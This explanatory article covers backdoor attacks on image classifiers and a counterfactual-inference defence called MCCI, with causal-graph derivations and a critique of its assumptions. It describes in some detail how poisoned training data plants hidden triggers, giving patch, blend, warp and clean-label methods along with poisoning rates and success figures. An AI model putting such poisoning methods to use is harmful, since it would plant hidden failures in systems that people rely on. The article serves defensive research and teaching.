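# Counterfactual inference at test time: predicting what a classifier would say if a suspicious input were clean

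## Backdoor attacks and the label a defender wants back

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "frog" or "ship". A backdoor attack tampers with the classifier's training so that it works normally on ordinary pictures but returns a label chosen by the attacker whenever a picture contains a hidden mark, called the trigger. One proposed remedy, counterfactual inference at test time, is to estimate which label the classifier would have returned for a suspicious picture if nobody had attacked it, and to use that label as the answer. *Mind Control Through Causal Inference* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) builds a method called MCCI on this idea.

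### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats and ships. Suppose an attacker can alter the training set. She paints a patch of 3 by 3 pixels into a corner of some cat pictures and changes their labels from "cat" to "ship". "Ship" is the target label, the one she wants, and "cat" is the original label, the correct one for the unaltered picture. Somebody else then trains a classifier on the whole set.

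Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error on the labelled examples. Ears and whiskers cannot account for the "ship" labels, because thousands of other pictures with ears and whiskers carry the label "cat". The patch can account for them, since every picture that has it is labelled "ship". So the network picks up two rules, one that leads from cat features to "cat" and one that leads from the patch to "ship", and the second overrides the first when both apply. Cats without a patch still come out as cats. (Real experiments usually stamp pictures from every class, so the patch turns frogs and trucks into ships as well. Hu and colleagues poison 10% of the training set by default, which on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images.)

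Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first showed how well this works. Their backdoored classifier of handwritten digits made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean digits than a normally trained one, but gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered digits. They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs with triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and it classified over 90% of the stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. When they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tests such a model on held-out clean pictures sees nothing wrong, because the second rule applies only to pictures with the trigger. Inside the sign detector, however, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

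The attacker may not need many images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images. They added 57 images of faces with a particular pair of sunglasses pasted on, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### The attacks in later experiments

Researchers test defences against a fairly standard set of attacks, which differ mainly in what the trigger looks like. Hu and colleagues used six.

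- BadNets is the patch from the cat example.
- Blend, which comes from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture faintly over the whole image. If $x$ is the original and $k$ the overlay (a Hello Kitty drawing in their tests), the result is $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how visible the overlay is. An attacker can keep $\alpha$ small in the training data, to escape notice, and raise it at test time, when a stronger overlay works better.
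- WaNet pastes nothing on. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the picture slightly according to a fixed, smooth warping field. They also train on pictures warped in other ways, with their correct labels, so that only the one chosen warp sets off the backdoor.
- ISSBA uses a neural network to write a different, invisible pattern into each picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) introduced it as a break with earlier attacks, most of which reuse one fixed trigger.
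- LC, the clean-label attack, leaves every label correct. The attacker stamps only pictures that really do show ships.
- TUAP uses a targeted universal adversarial perturbation, one small pattern of pixel changes that pushes a wide range of pictures towards the target label.

Subtler triggers are harder for people to spot. When Nguyen and Tran asked viewers to tell tampered pictures from clean ones, they misjudged 28% of the WaNet set, compared with less than 8% for each of four older attacks. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) separates universal triggers, such as the patch and the overlay, from sample-specific ones like ISSBA's. A defender can find and screen for a single recurring pattern only when the trigger is universal, so this approach doesn't work against ISSBA.

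The clean-label attack needs more explanation, because at first sight it should fail. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried the naive version, a patch on correctly labelled pictures of the target class, and it did fail: even at 25% poisoning the success rate passed 50% for only one class. The network can recognise a ship by its hull, so it has little reason to learn the patch. Their fix is to distort the ship pictures first, just enough that the ship features become hard for a network to use while a person still sees a ship. The patch is then the easier clue. (Hu and colleagues credit their LC attack to a 2018 paper called *Poison Frogs*. Turner and colleagues class that work as an attack on particular test images, which is a different thing from a backdoor, and their own paper is the better guide to how LC operates.)

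TUAP is also unusual because a universal perturbation can fool a classifier that nobody has poisoned. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) treats the existence of such patterns as a systemic vulnerability of the model. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an attacker can choose any backdoor trigger, whereas the shape of a universal perturbation depends on the model, and universal perturbations usually succeed less often. In the TUAP attack, as *Hide and Seek* (2022) describes it, the attacker computes perturbations for individual images, combines them step by step into one universal pattern, and uses that pattern as the backdoor trigger.

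The six attacks differ in strength. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, Hu and colleagues measured success rates above 99% for the first four attacks, 87.66% for TUAP and 68.21% for LC. This fits the general finding in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that clean-label attacks need more poisoned data and still succeed less often. A low success rate after defence is therefore a smaller achievement against LC than against BadNets.

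Two other datasets recur in the experiments. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes and roughly 39,000 training images, which most experimenters shrink to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet subset that Hu and colleagues use has ten classes of 224 by 224 pixel photographs, with only 9,469 training images and 3,925 test images.

### Reject, avoid or recover

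Now the trained classifier receives a cat picture with the patch. A defender could want the system to refuse to classify the picture, to return some label other than "ship" so that the attacker does not get the label she wanted, or to return the correct label, "cat".

Refusing to classify a suspicious input is often good enough. A website that screens uploaded photographs can reject one and ask for another. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that meets a traffic sign with an adversarial sticker on it. Refusal is useless there because the car cannot ignore the sign and has to act within a few seconds.

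Avoiding the attacker's target label is not enough to keep a self-driving car safe. Suppose the attacker wants a stop sign classified as a speed limit, and the defended classifier returns "priority road" instead. The attack has technically failed, but the car still drives into the junction. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work on training with poisoned data concentrated on suppressing the target label and neglected the correct one. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) say the goal at prediction time is to "reject or correct" malicious inputs. Counterfactual inference aims only to correct them.

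### Three rates, and why a low one can mislead

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a clean test picture, $y$ for its original label, $T(x)$ for the same picture with the trigger added and $t$ for the target label. Three rates then describe how a defence performs:

- Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untouched test pictures for which $f(x) = y$.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures for which $f(T(x)) = t$.
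- Recovery rate (ARR, for "attack recovery rate") is the share of triggered pictures for which $f(T(x)) = y$.

A good defence keeps CA high, pushes ASR towards zero and brings ARR close to CA. ARR is unlikely to exceed CA, since a classifier that mistakes a clean cat for a dog will probably do so with the patch as well. Some papers use other names for ARR, such as "poisoned accuracy" in the work of Ahlers and colleagues.

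Much of the literature reports only CA and ASR. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines both in its list of the most common metrics but includes no recovery rate. ASR counts only predictions of the attacker's chosen label, so it misses every other wrong answer. Hu and colleagues tested ASD, a defence that sorts suspect training pictures from trusted ones during training, against ISSBA on CIFAR-10. ASD cut the ASR from 99.42% to 4.16%, but the ARR was only 12.60%.

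Out of every 1,000 triggered pictures, about 42 received the target label, 126 received the right one, and 832 received some other wrong label. Random guessing among ten classes would have got about 100 right. The classifier still had 76.79% accuracy on clean pictures in the same test, so it was not generally broken. The trigger now rarely produced the target label, but it still kept the classifier from labeling most triggered pictures correctly.

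Another defence in the same comparison, ABL, had an ASR of 0.94% against the same attack and an ARR of 85.03%. On ASR alone the two differ by about three percentage points. On recovery they differ by more than seventy. Nor is the ASD result a fluke of one run:

| ASD against ISSBA, as measured by Hu and colleagues | ASR (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.16 | 12.60 |
| CIFAR-10, with randomly cropped and flipped training pictures | 3.76 | 24.23 |
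| ImageNet subset | 9.63 | 13.26 |
| GTSRB | 3.51 | 6.41 |

ASD fails only against certain attacks. Against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 0.35% and an ARR of 85.91%, about as good as any method in the comparison. These numbers come from researchers who proposed a rival method and ran the baselines themselves.

ASR and ARR can count the same pictures, which affects how to read all such figures. In a ten-class test set, one picture in ten may already belong to the target class. If the target class is "ship", then "ship" is both the target label and the correct answer for a ship with a patch on it. Turner and colleagues leave these pictures out when they compute ASR, which is cleaner. The formulas in Hu and colleagues do not mention an exclusion, and in one row of their results (a defence called CBD against Blend) ASR and ARR add up to 109%, which would be impossible if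 each picture counted towards only one rate. So the figure of 832 is a minimum, and the true one could be as high as 874. The overlap also means that a completely backdoored ten-class model can show an ARR of around 10% without having recovered anything, because it still labels ships with the trigger as ships.

### What the defender controls

Which of these aims a defender can achieve depends on how much of the system they can access. Wu and colleagues divide a model's life cycle into five stages, from before training to prediction. For backdoors, three levels of access matter most.

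The defender with the most control trains the model herself. She has the poisoned dataset, chooses the network and training procedure, and can discard or reweight examples. Hu and colleagues assume a defender with this full control who does not know which or how many pictures carry a trigger, or what the trigger looks like.

A defender who receives a finished model and has access to its internals may also have a small set of clean pictures. She can retrain the weights, prune some of them, or leave them alone and correct the numbers that pass between the layers while the model processes a picture, as Ahlers and colleagues do.

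A defender with the least control can only submit pictures and read the labels, as with a classifier that a company rents out over the internet. She can still alter a picture before submitting it, in the hope of destroying the trigger, or submit several altered copies and compare the labels.

Papers that use the same attack sometimes make different assumptions about what the attacker controls. Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for an attacker who trains the model and hands it over, so they set aside defences that work during training. Hu and colleagues use WaNet to poison the data, and the defender still trains the model. A good result in their setting does not carry over to Nguyen and Tran's. MCCI requires the defender to control training, because it gives the classifier an extra input that must be present while the network learns. Anyone who downloads a trained classifier would have to retrain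 it to use the method.

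## Observed, interventional and counterfactual predictions for a poisoned input

MCCI's extra input comes from an argument in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of changing something. In this argument, the attack is a hidden common cause. It adds the patch to the picture and sets the label to "ship", so patches and ship labels occur together in the training data even though adding a patch doesn't make the pictured object a ship. Hu and colleagues take the standard statistical method for removing a common cause's influence and apply it to the poisoned dataset.

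### The attack as a common cause

A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph for a poisoned dataset has three variables: the image $I$, its label in the dataset $Y$, and the attack $A$, which is 1 if the attacker tampered with the example and 0 if she left it alone. An arrow runs from $I$ to $Y$ because people normally label an image by looking at it. Arrows also run from $A$ to $I$, because the attacker paints on the patch, and from $A$ to $Y$, because she changes the label from "cat" to "ship".

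Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, were the first to draw this graph, at least by their own account: they wrote that nobody had yet used causal inference to analyse backdoor attacks. Software can sometimes infer a causal graph from data, but this is hard with images, so they relied on what they knew about how attacks work. (They write $B$ for the attack and $X$ for the image. The letters here are the ones Hu and colleagues use.)

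Relying on prior knowledge in this way is normal. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that every causal conclusion from purely observational data depends on some causal assumption that is untestable from that data. In medicine, the assumption might be a debatable guess about why some patients chose a treatment. The arrows out of $A$ are easier to justify, because they describe what an attacker does when she stamps a picture and relabels it.

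The arrow from $I$ to $Y$ is easier to dispute, since one could say that the animal in front of the camera causes both the pixels and the label. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) take the view that the pixels cause human annotators to label a picture as they do. That view fits any dataset whose annotators worked from the pictures alone.

The graph makes sense only if $Y$ is the label in the dataset. Hu and colleagues at one point describe the outcome as the model's prediction, but a trained classifier computes its prediction from the picture alone. The attack could then affect the prediction only through the picture, and there would be no separate arrow from $A$ to $Y$. Training makes the classifier's output an estimate of how often each label occurs among pictures like the one it receives.

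A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Here the confounder $A$ opens a second route between image and label, $I \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$, in addition to the direct one. Causal statisticians call a route that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause a "backdoor path", and they call the usual way of correcting for it "backdoor adjustment". Both terms are older than backdoor attacks on neural networks and unrelated to them.

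### Three weightings of the same probabilities

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains how to correct for confounding with an example of 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women, some of whom took a drug. Among the men, 93% of those who took it recovered, compared with 87% of those who did not. Among the women, the figures were 73% and 69%. The drug helped both groups, but it appears harmful in the pooled figures because most of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without it.

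To get the effect of the drug itself, one averages the recovery rates for each sex, weighted by the shares of men and women in the whole group. If everybody took the drug, $0.93 \times 357/700 + 0.73 \times 343/700 = 83.2\%$ would recover. If nobody did, the same sum with 0.87 and 0.69 gives 78.2%. The drug therefore adds about five percentage points to the recovery rate.

Pearl writes $do(x)$ for an action that sets the variable $X$ to the value $x$ for everyone, as opposed to merely observing who happens to have that value. On the graph, such an action deletes every arrow into $X$, since sex no longer has any influence on who takes the drug. The calculation above is an instance of the adjustment formula:

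$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

In the poisoned dataset, the image takes the place of the drug and the attack takes the place of the patient's sex. An ordinary classifier estimates the observed prediction, the probability of each label among pictures like $i$. By the law of total probability, one can split it by whether an attack took place:

$$P(y \mid i) = \sum_a P(y \mid i, a)\,P(a \mid i)$$

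The weight $P(a \mid i)$ is the probability of an attack given the picture $i$. By Bayes' rule, it equals $P(a)\,P(i \mid a)/P(i)$, and Hu and colleagues identify the factor $P(i \mid a)/P(i)$ as the source of the bias. Suppose that 10% of the training pictures are poisoned and that only poisoned pictures have the patch. For a picture with the patch, the factor is 10 when $a = 1$ and 0 when $a = 0$, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 100%.

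The interventional prediction is the probability of each label if somebody set the image to $i$ by hand. Hu and colleagues derive it in the following steps:

1. Split by the attack as before, which gives $\sum_a P(y \mid do(i), a)\,P(a \mid do(i))$.
2. Replace $P(y \mid do(i), a)$ with $P(y \mid i, a)$. With $A$ fixed, the graph has no common cause left, so it makes no difference whether somebody set the picture or merely found it. This step also needs an assumption called modularity: changing how the picture came about leaves the way people label pictures as it was.
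3. Replace $P(a \mid do(i))$ with $P(a)$. A picture that somebody set by hand carries no information about whether the attacker was at work.

The result is the adjustment formula with $A$ as the confounder:

$$P(y \mid do(i)) = \sum_a P(y \mid i, a)\,P(a)$$

Under Pearl's test, adjusting for a set of variables is enough if none of them is an effect of the supposed cause and together they block every path that begins with an arrow into that cause. In the graph, $A$ passes because it is not an effect of the image and it sits on the only such path.

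There is a simpler quantity still. For any set of variables that passes the test, Pearl shows that intervening and observing give the same answer within each group. In the drug example this means that one can read off the effect among men, 93% against 87%, without any averaging. For the poisoned dataset, it gives what one might call the no-attack prediction:

$$P(y \mid do(i), A=0) = P(y \mid i, A=0)$$

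All three predictions are built from the same ingredients, $P(y \mid i, A=1)$ and $P(y \mid i, A=0)$. They differ only in the weights. The observed prediction weights the two by how likely an attack is given the picture, the interventional prediction by how common attacks are in the dataset, and the no-attack prediction puts all the weight on $A=0$. (Hu and colleagues write $E[Y \mid \cdot]$, where $Y$ is a list with one entry per class. It comes to the same thing.)

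### A cat with a patch at different poisoning rates

Made-up numbers show how far apart the three can be. Let $i$ be a cat with the patch and suppose

- $P(\text{ship} \mid i, A=1) = 0.99$ and $P(\text{cat} \mid i, A=1) = 0.01$,
- $P(\text{ship} \mid i, A=0) = 0.02$ and $P(\text{cat} \mid i, A=0) = 0.90$, with the remaining 0.08 spread over the other classes.

Only attacked pictures have the patch, so the observed prediction is "ship" with probability 0.99. At 10% poisoning, the interventional prediction gives "cat" a probability of $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.811$ and "ship" $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.117$. The same sums for other poisoning rates give this table:

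| Poisoned share of training pictures | Observed (cat / ship) | Interventional (cat / ship) | No-attack (cat / ship) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.811 / 0.117 | 0.90 / 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.722 / 0.214 | 0.90 / 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 0.90 / 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.277 / 0.699 | 0.90 / 0.02 |

The interventional prediction changes from "cat" to "ship" at a poisoning rate $p$ of about 47%, where $0.90(1-p) + 0.01p$ equals $0.02(1-p) + 0.99p$. The no-attack prediction does not depend on the poisoning rate, so it remains "cat".

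The adjustment is designed to remove the influence of the attack, but it still lets "ship" win because $do(i)$ deletes only the arrow from $A$ to $I$ and leaves the arrow from $A$ to $Y$. In the world that the formula describes, the attacker no longer decides which pictures have a patch, but she still labels 10% or 70% of them "ship".

The attacker labels every image she attacks "ship", so an unpatched cat image with $A=1$ would also have a high probability of the label "ship". At 70% poisoning, the interventional prediction for an ordinary cat image would therefore be "ship" too, which is no use to a defender.

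### The theorem and the prediction step

Hu and colleagues prove their theorem for the interventional prediction, but when MCCI classifies a picture, it estimates the no-attack prediction, which they write as $E[Y \mid do(i), A=0]$. To do this, it gives the network a clean spectrum (the frequency content of one or more untampered images) as a sign that no attack took place. MCCI never takes the average over $P(a)$ that the theorem prescribes, either in training or in prediction.

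The theorem still supports one part of the design, giving the classifier two inputs. Both predictions require $P(y \mid i, a)$, which a network can estimate only if it receives something that stands for $a$ alongside the picture. The simpler identity for a single group separately justifies setting $A=0$ at prediction time.

In one experiment, MCCI came closer to the counterfactual prediction than to the interventional one. Hu and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch at six poisoning rates: 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 70%. With a clean spectrum averaged over many pictures, the mean ASR across the six rates was 1%, the mean recovery rate 81% and the mean clean accuracy 82%. If MCCI had computed the interventional prediction, it should have predicted "ship" at 50% and 70%, and a failure at even one of these rates would have raised the mean ASR to well over 10%. The tipping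 point of 47% depends on the invented numbers, but it lies near one half whenever the label is about equally predictable with and without an attack.

So the mismatch between proof and method does not harm the results, and the method is better without the averaging. But because of the mismatch, the theorem does not guarantee MCCI's outputs.

### Pearl's counterfactual takes the patch off

Hu and colleagues call their prediction step "counterfactual outcome estimation". The question behind it is which label a particular picture would have if it were clean. This question is counterfactual because it concerns one particular picture and supposes that something that happened to it did not happen.

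Pearl and colleagues illustrate the difference between counterfactual and interventional questions with a driver who took a surface road home, needed an hour, and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. Sending randomly chosen drivers down the freeway would give an average time, but that average ignores the evidence that the hour on the surface road provides about this driver and that evening's traffic. The $do$ notation cannot express the driver's question because it cannot distinguish the actual driving time from the hypothetical one.

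Pearl's own definition starts from a model with an equation for each variable and a set of background factors $U$ that make one individual different from another. The counterfactual $Y_x(u)$ is the value of $Y$ for the individual $u$ after one replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$. Computing it takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Pearl and colleagues go through them for a student named Joe, with all quantities in standard deviations above the average. In their model, homework $H$ and exam score $Y$ depend on the time $X$ in a remedial programme:

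$$H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

Joe has $X = 0.5$, $H = 1$ and $Y = 1.5$. What would he have scored with twice the homework?

- Abduction works out the background factors from the evidence. Here $U_H = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and $U_Y = 1.5 - 0.35 - 0.4 = 0.75$.
- Action replaces the equation for homework with $H = 2$.
- Prediction solves the changed model with Joe's own background factors: $Y = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9$.

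The same steps work for the cat. Let $s$ be the original photograph. The equation for the image gives $I = s$ if $A = 0$ and $I = T(s)$, the photograph with the trigger, if $A = 1$. The equation for the label gives the label an honest annotator would give $I$ if $A = 0$, and "ship" if $A = 1$.

Abduction now means working back from the patched picture to $s$. With the BadNets patch, the defender must guess the nine pixels underneath. With Blend, a defender who knew the overlay $k$ and its strength $\alpha$ could recover the original exactly, apart from rounding, as $(i - \alpha k)/(1-\alpha)$. The action step sets $A$ to 0, and the prediction step runs the equations again. Because the equation for the image depends on $A$, the patch disappears. The annotator sees the original photograph and writes "cat".

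MCCI still gives the main network the triggered picture and changes only the indication of an attack. In Pearl's notation, undoing the attack is $Y_{A=0}(u)$, whereas MCCI aims to estimate $Y_{I=i,\,A=0}(u)$, which also holds the image fixed at its triggered version. This second quantity is what an honest annotator would write for the picture with the patch still in it.

Asking the question this way is practical because abduction requires the defender to know or find the trigger, and Hu and colleagues assume that she knows nothing about it. For a small patch, the two questions also have the same answer, because an image of a cat with nine altered pixels in the corner still looks like a cat.

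They can differ if the trigger hides the subject. If an attacker makes the Hello Kitty overlay in Blend opaque enough, the picture mostly shows Hello Kitty, and an honest annotator might no longer label it "cat". The defender wants the label the image had before the attacker added the trigger, so Pearl's version is the right one in that case.

TUAP raises a different problem, because its universal pattern can push even an unpoisoned network towards the target label. Changing the network's input to indicate no attack does not remove the pattern from the pixels. On the ImageNet subset, MCCI's ASR against TUAP was 10.16% with an averaged clean spectrum and 8.87% with the spectrum of a single picture, compared with below 4% for every other attack. The pattern's remaining effect would explain the difference, but Hu and colleagues did not test for it, and on CIFAR-10 the corresponding ASRs for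 TUAP were only 0.73% and 2.54%.

$E[Y \mid do(i), A=0]$ is an interventional quantity for a subgroup. It describes unattacked examples whose image is set to $i$, and does not use the fact that this picture was attacked. Under the graph, if anything else that affects the label, such as an annotator's carelessness, is unrelated to the attack and to the picture, then knowing about the attack adds no information about the label of a fixed picture with $A=0$. The interventional and counterfactual quantities are then equal, provided the data determine them.

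### No training picture has the trigger without the attack

The theorem requires that the attack be the only common cause of image and label, but real datasets have others. Liu and colleagues give the example of sea turtles and tortoises. Most pictures of sea turtles have a blue background, so a classifier can learn to rely on the water and ignore the animal. Adjusting for the attack does not correct this. It matters little for recovering labels, because a classifier that relies on the background will usually do so with or without a patch, and its mistakes already count against clean accuracy.

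The other condition, positivity, is a more serious problem. It requires every combination of values that one conditions on to be possible. The drug example included men and women who took the drug and men and women who did not, so each of the four recovery rates came from real patients. Here, the combinations are pictures with and without the patch, each with and without an attack.

If the patch is visible in the pixels and only the attacker puts it there, then the picture settles whether an attack took place. $A$ is a function of $I$. There are patched pictures with $A=1$ and unpatched pictures with $A=0$, but no patched picture with $A=0$. By definition

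$$P(\text{cat} \mid i, A=0) = \frac{P(\text{cat}, i, A=0)}{P(i, A=0)}$$

and for a patched picture both the top and the bottom are zero. The 0.90 in the numerical example is therefore an assumption that no amount of poisoned data could confirm or refute. Hu and colleagues list positivity among their assumptions, and explain in an appendix that violating it means conditioning on an event of probability zero. They do not discuss whether a dataset with a visible trigger satisfies it.

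Suppose a network receives a picture and a perfectly reliable signal of whether there is an attack. It could learn either of two rules. Under rule P, it ignores the patch, answering "ship" if the signal indicates an attack and otherwise classifying the animal or object. Under rule Q, it ignores the signal, answering "ship" if the picture has a patch and otherwise classifying the animal or object.

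| Picture and signal | In the training data? | Rule P | Rule Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no attack | yes | cat | cat |
| Cat with patch, attack | yes | ship | ship |
| Cat with patch, no attack | no | cat | ship |

The two rules give the same answer on every training example, so they have the same training error. Their answers differ only on the combination that MCCI uses at prediction time. Neither the data nor the theorem favours rule P. Whether the defence works depends on which rule the network learns, which in turn depends on its architecture and on which clues are easier to pick up.

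Collecting more poisoned data would never produce a patched cat with $A=0$. This differs from ordinary generalisation in machine learning. A new photograph of a cat is also missing from the training set, but it comes from the same source as the thousands of cats there, so more data would bring ever closer matches.

We can fill the gap by also assuming that an honest annotator's label depends only on certain features of the picture, such as ears and whiskers, and that the trigger leaves them intact. We can then condition on these features instead of the full image. Plenty of unattacked pictures have ears and whiskers, so the probability of "cat" given those features and $A=0$ is well defined, and it is high. The assumption is reasonable for a patch in the corner, but the network must still find the right features and keep the patch out of them. MCCI's division into a large image branch and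 a small indicator branch is supposed to achieve this. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of why the branches divide the work this way is empirical, with no provable guarantee.

Positivity can also hold if the trigger sometimes appears for harmless reasons. Gu and colleagues used a Post-it note on a stop sign as the trigger, and people could put notes on signs without meaning to attack a classifier. If the training data contained many stop signs with harmless notes and correct labels, it would include the missing combination. The note would then predict the target label less reliably, and the backdoor would be weaker. A defender who knew the trigger could create such examples by stamping it on clean pictures and keeping their labels, but the defender in this setting does not know it.

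### A stand-in for the attack variable

So far the signal for the attack has been perfect, but in practice the defender isn't told which images the attacker altered. Zhang and colleagues wrote down the same adjustment formula two years before MCCI but decided against using it because they considered the attack variable "hardly detectable and measurable". Their defence, CBD, instead tries to separate the attack's influence inside the network.

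Hu and colleagues get around the difficulty by using the picture's frequency spectrum as the attack indicator, since many triggers leave unusual traces there. But the spectrum is computed from the picture, so it is an effect of $I$, and the adjustment criterion they quote excludes effects of $I$. It does so because, as Pearl and colleagues explain, conditioning on an effect of the supposed cause can block or distort the influence one wants to measure.

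In this case one can say exactly what goes wrong. The transform from picture to spectrum is reversible, so the spectrum contains the same information as the picture in another form. Adding it as a second input cannot change the best possible prediction:

$$P(y \mid i, \text{spectrum of } i) = P(y \mid i)$$

A network that fits the training data well will therefore still predict "ship" when it receives a patched cat picture with that picture's own spectrum. Only swapping in a clean spectrum can recover the correct label. The swap creates a pair that never occurs in training, where each picture comes with its own spectrum. Untouched pictures also end up in such pairs, because MCCI gives them the same substitute spectrum.

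Hu and colleagues describe the spectrum as a proof of concept and suggest that better detectors of triggered inputs could replace it. A better detector would give a cleaner signal, which might make rule P easier to learn, but it would not restore positivity. The output of a detector that examines only the picture is still a function of the picture, and even with perfect knowledge of $A$, there would be no cases with a trigger but no attack.

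### Clean-label attacks and the arrow from attack to label

The clean-label attack (LC) doesn't change any labels, so the arrow from $A$ to $Y$ represents no effect. If anything, the label influences the attack, because the attacker stamps the patch only on pictures labeled "ship". Patches and ship labels are still correlated in the data, but the attack is no longer a common cause of image and label.

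The probabilities in the cat example also lose their meaning with LC. No training picture shows a patched cat, so even the observed prediction $P(y \mid i)$ is undefined for such an image. When a backdoored network classifies a patched cat as a ship, it is extrapolating from patched ships. The attacker relabels nothing, so an honest annotator decides every label, including those of attacked images. Setting the image to a patched cat would therefore give "cat" at any poisoning rate, and the adjustment would have no relabelling to average over.

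With an averaged clean spectrum, MCCI recovered the original label of 81.43% of LC's triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, against a clean accuracy of 85.51%. Part of this result is not due to MCCI, since LC often fails even without a defence. Even so, the method did well against an attack that its causal graph does not describe. Rule P explains this more plausibly than the adjustment formula does. LC also makes the patch an easy clue to the label "ship", and a network that learns this clue from the indicator is less likely to learn it from the picture.

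## Training a classifier with a separate attack indicator

MCCI consists of two networks that train together on the poisoned dataset. The image branch is an ordinary classifier without its last layer. For CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues use ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million weights. The indicator branch takes the image's frequency spectrum as input and has six convolutional layers with about half a million weights. If training goes as intended, the image branch learns to tell cats from ships and the indicator branch learns the trigger, so the whole network follows rule P.

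### One training step

Training uses the labels as they stand in the dataset, so a patched cat comes with the label "ship". Each batch of 128 pictures goes through these steps:

1. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) turns each picture $x$ into its spectrum.
2. The image branch turns the picture into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding.
3. The indicator branch turns the spectrum into a second embedding $z_f$, with 100 entries.
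4. A final layer $C$ takes the two lists, joined end to end, and computes a probability for each class.
5. The cross-entropy loss $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label $y$ in the dataset.
6. Both branches adjust their weights to reduce this loss.

Over the whole dataset, training therefore looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell\big(C([z, z_f]),\, y\big)\big], \qquad z = f_{\text{image}}(x), \quad z_f = f_{\text{indicator}}(\mathrm{DCT}(x))$$

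(The formula in the paper swaps the symbols $z$ and $z_f$, though the diagram has them the right way round. It also omits the weights of the final layer, which have to learn too.)

The indicator branch is trained on class labels alone, so it learns to indicate attacks only if that helps most in predicting those labels.

### What the transform does to a patch

Frequency in an image means how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, and a sharp edge needs high ones. The DCT, which JPEG compression also uses, describes a picture as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, from a uniform grey to very fine stripes and checks. The spectrum is the list of weights. For one colour channel with $N \times N$ pixel values $g_{x,y}$, the pattern with $k_x$ half-waves across and $k_y$ down has the weight

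$$D_{k_x,k_y} = w(k_x)\,w(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} g_{x,y}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)k_x\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)k_y\Big]$$

where the usual scaling is $w(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for all other $k$.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the effect of a trigger. If the brightness rises gently, as in 10, 12, 14, 16, the spectrum from the lowest frequency to the highest is 26, −4.5, 0, −0.3, with almost nothing at the two highest frequencies. If a trigger blackens the last pixel, the row becomes 10, 12, 14, 0 and the spectrum becomes 18, 6, −8, 4. Changing one pixel has altered all four weights, and the two highest frequencies are no longer close to zero.

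Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found the same effect in real attacks. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with and without various triggers. In clean pictures, the weights shrink quickly as the frequency rises, because colours mostly change gradually. Every existing trigger they examined added strong high frequencies. A patch does this because the DCT is linear, so the spectrum of a small, sharp-edged square adds to the spectrum of the rest of the picture.

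For Blend, they attribute the high frequencies to mixing two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the same linearity, the spectrum of a blend is the weighted average of the two pictures' spectra. If neither picture has much high-frequency content, the blend won't either. The hard outlines of the Hello Kitty drawing are a more likely source.

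They then trained a detector on spectra of clean pictures and of copies they had damaged with rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. The training data contained none of the triggers used in the test. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90.50% of the pictures with a BadNets patch and 96.30% of those with a Blend overlay. A detector that used pixels instead of spectra caught 1.38% and 30.90%, respectively.

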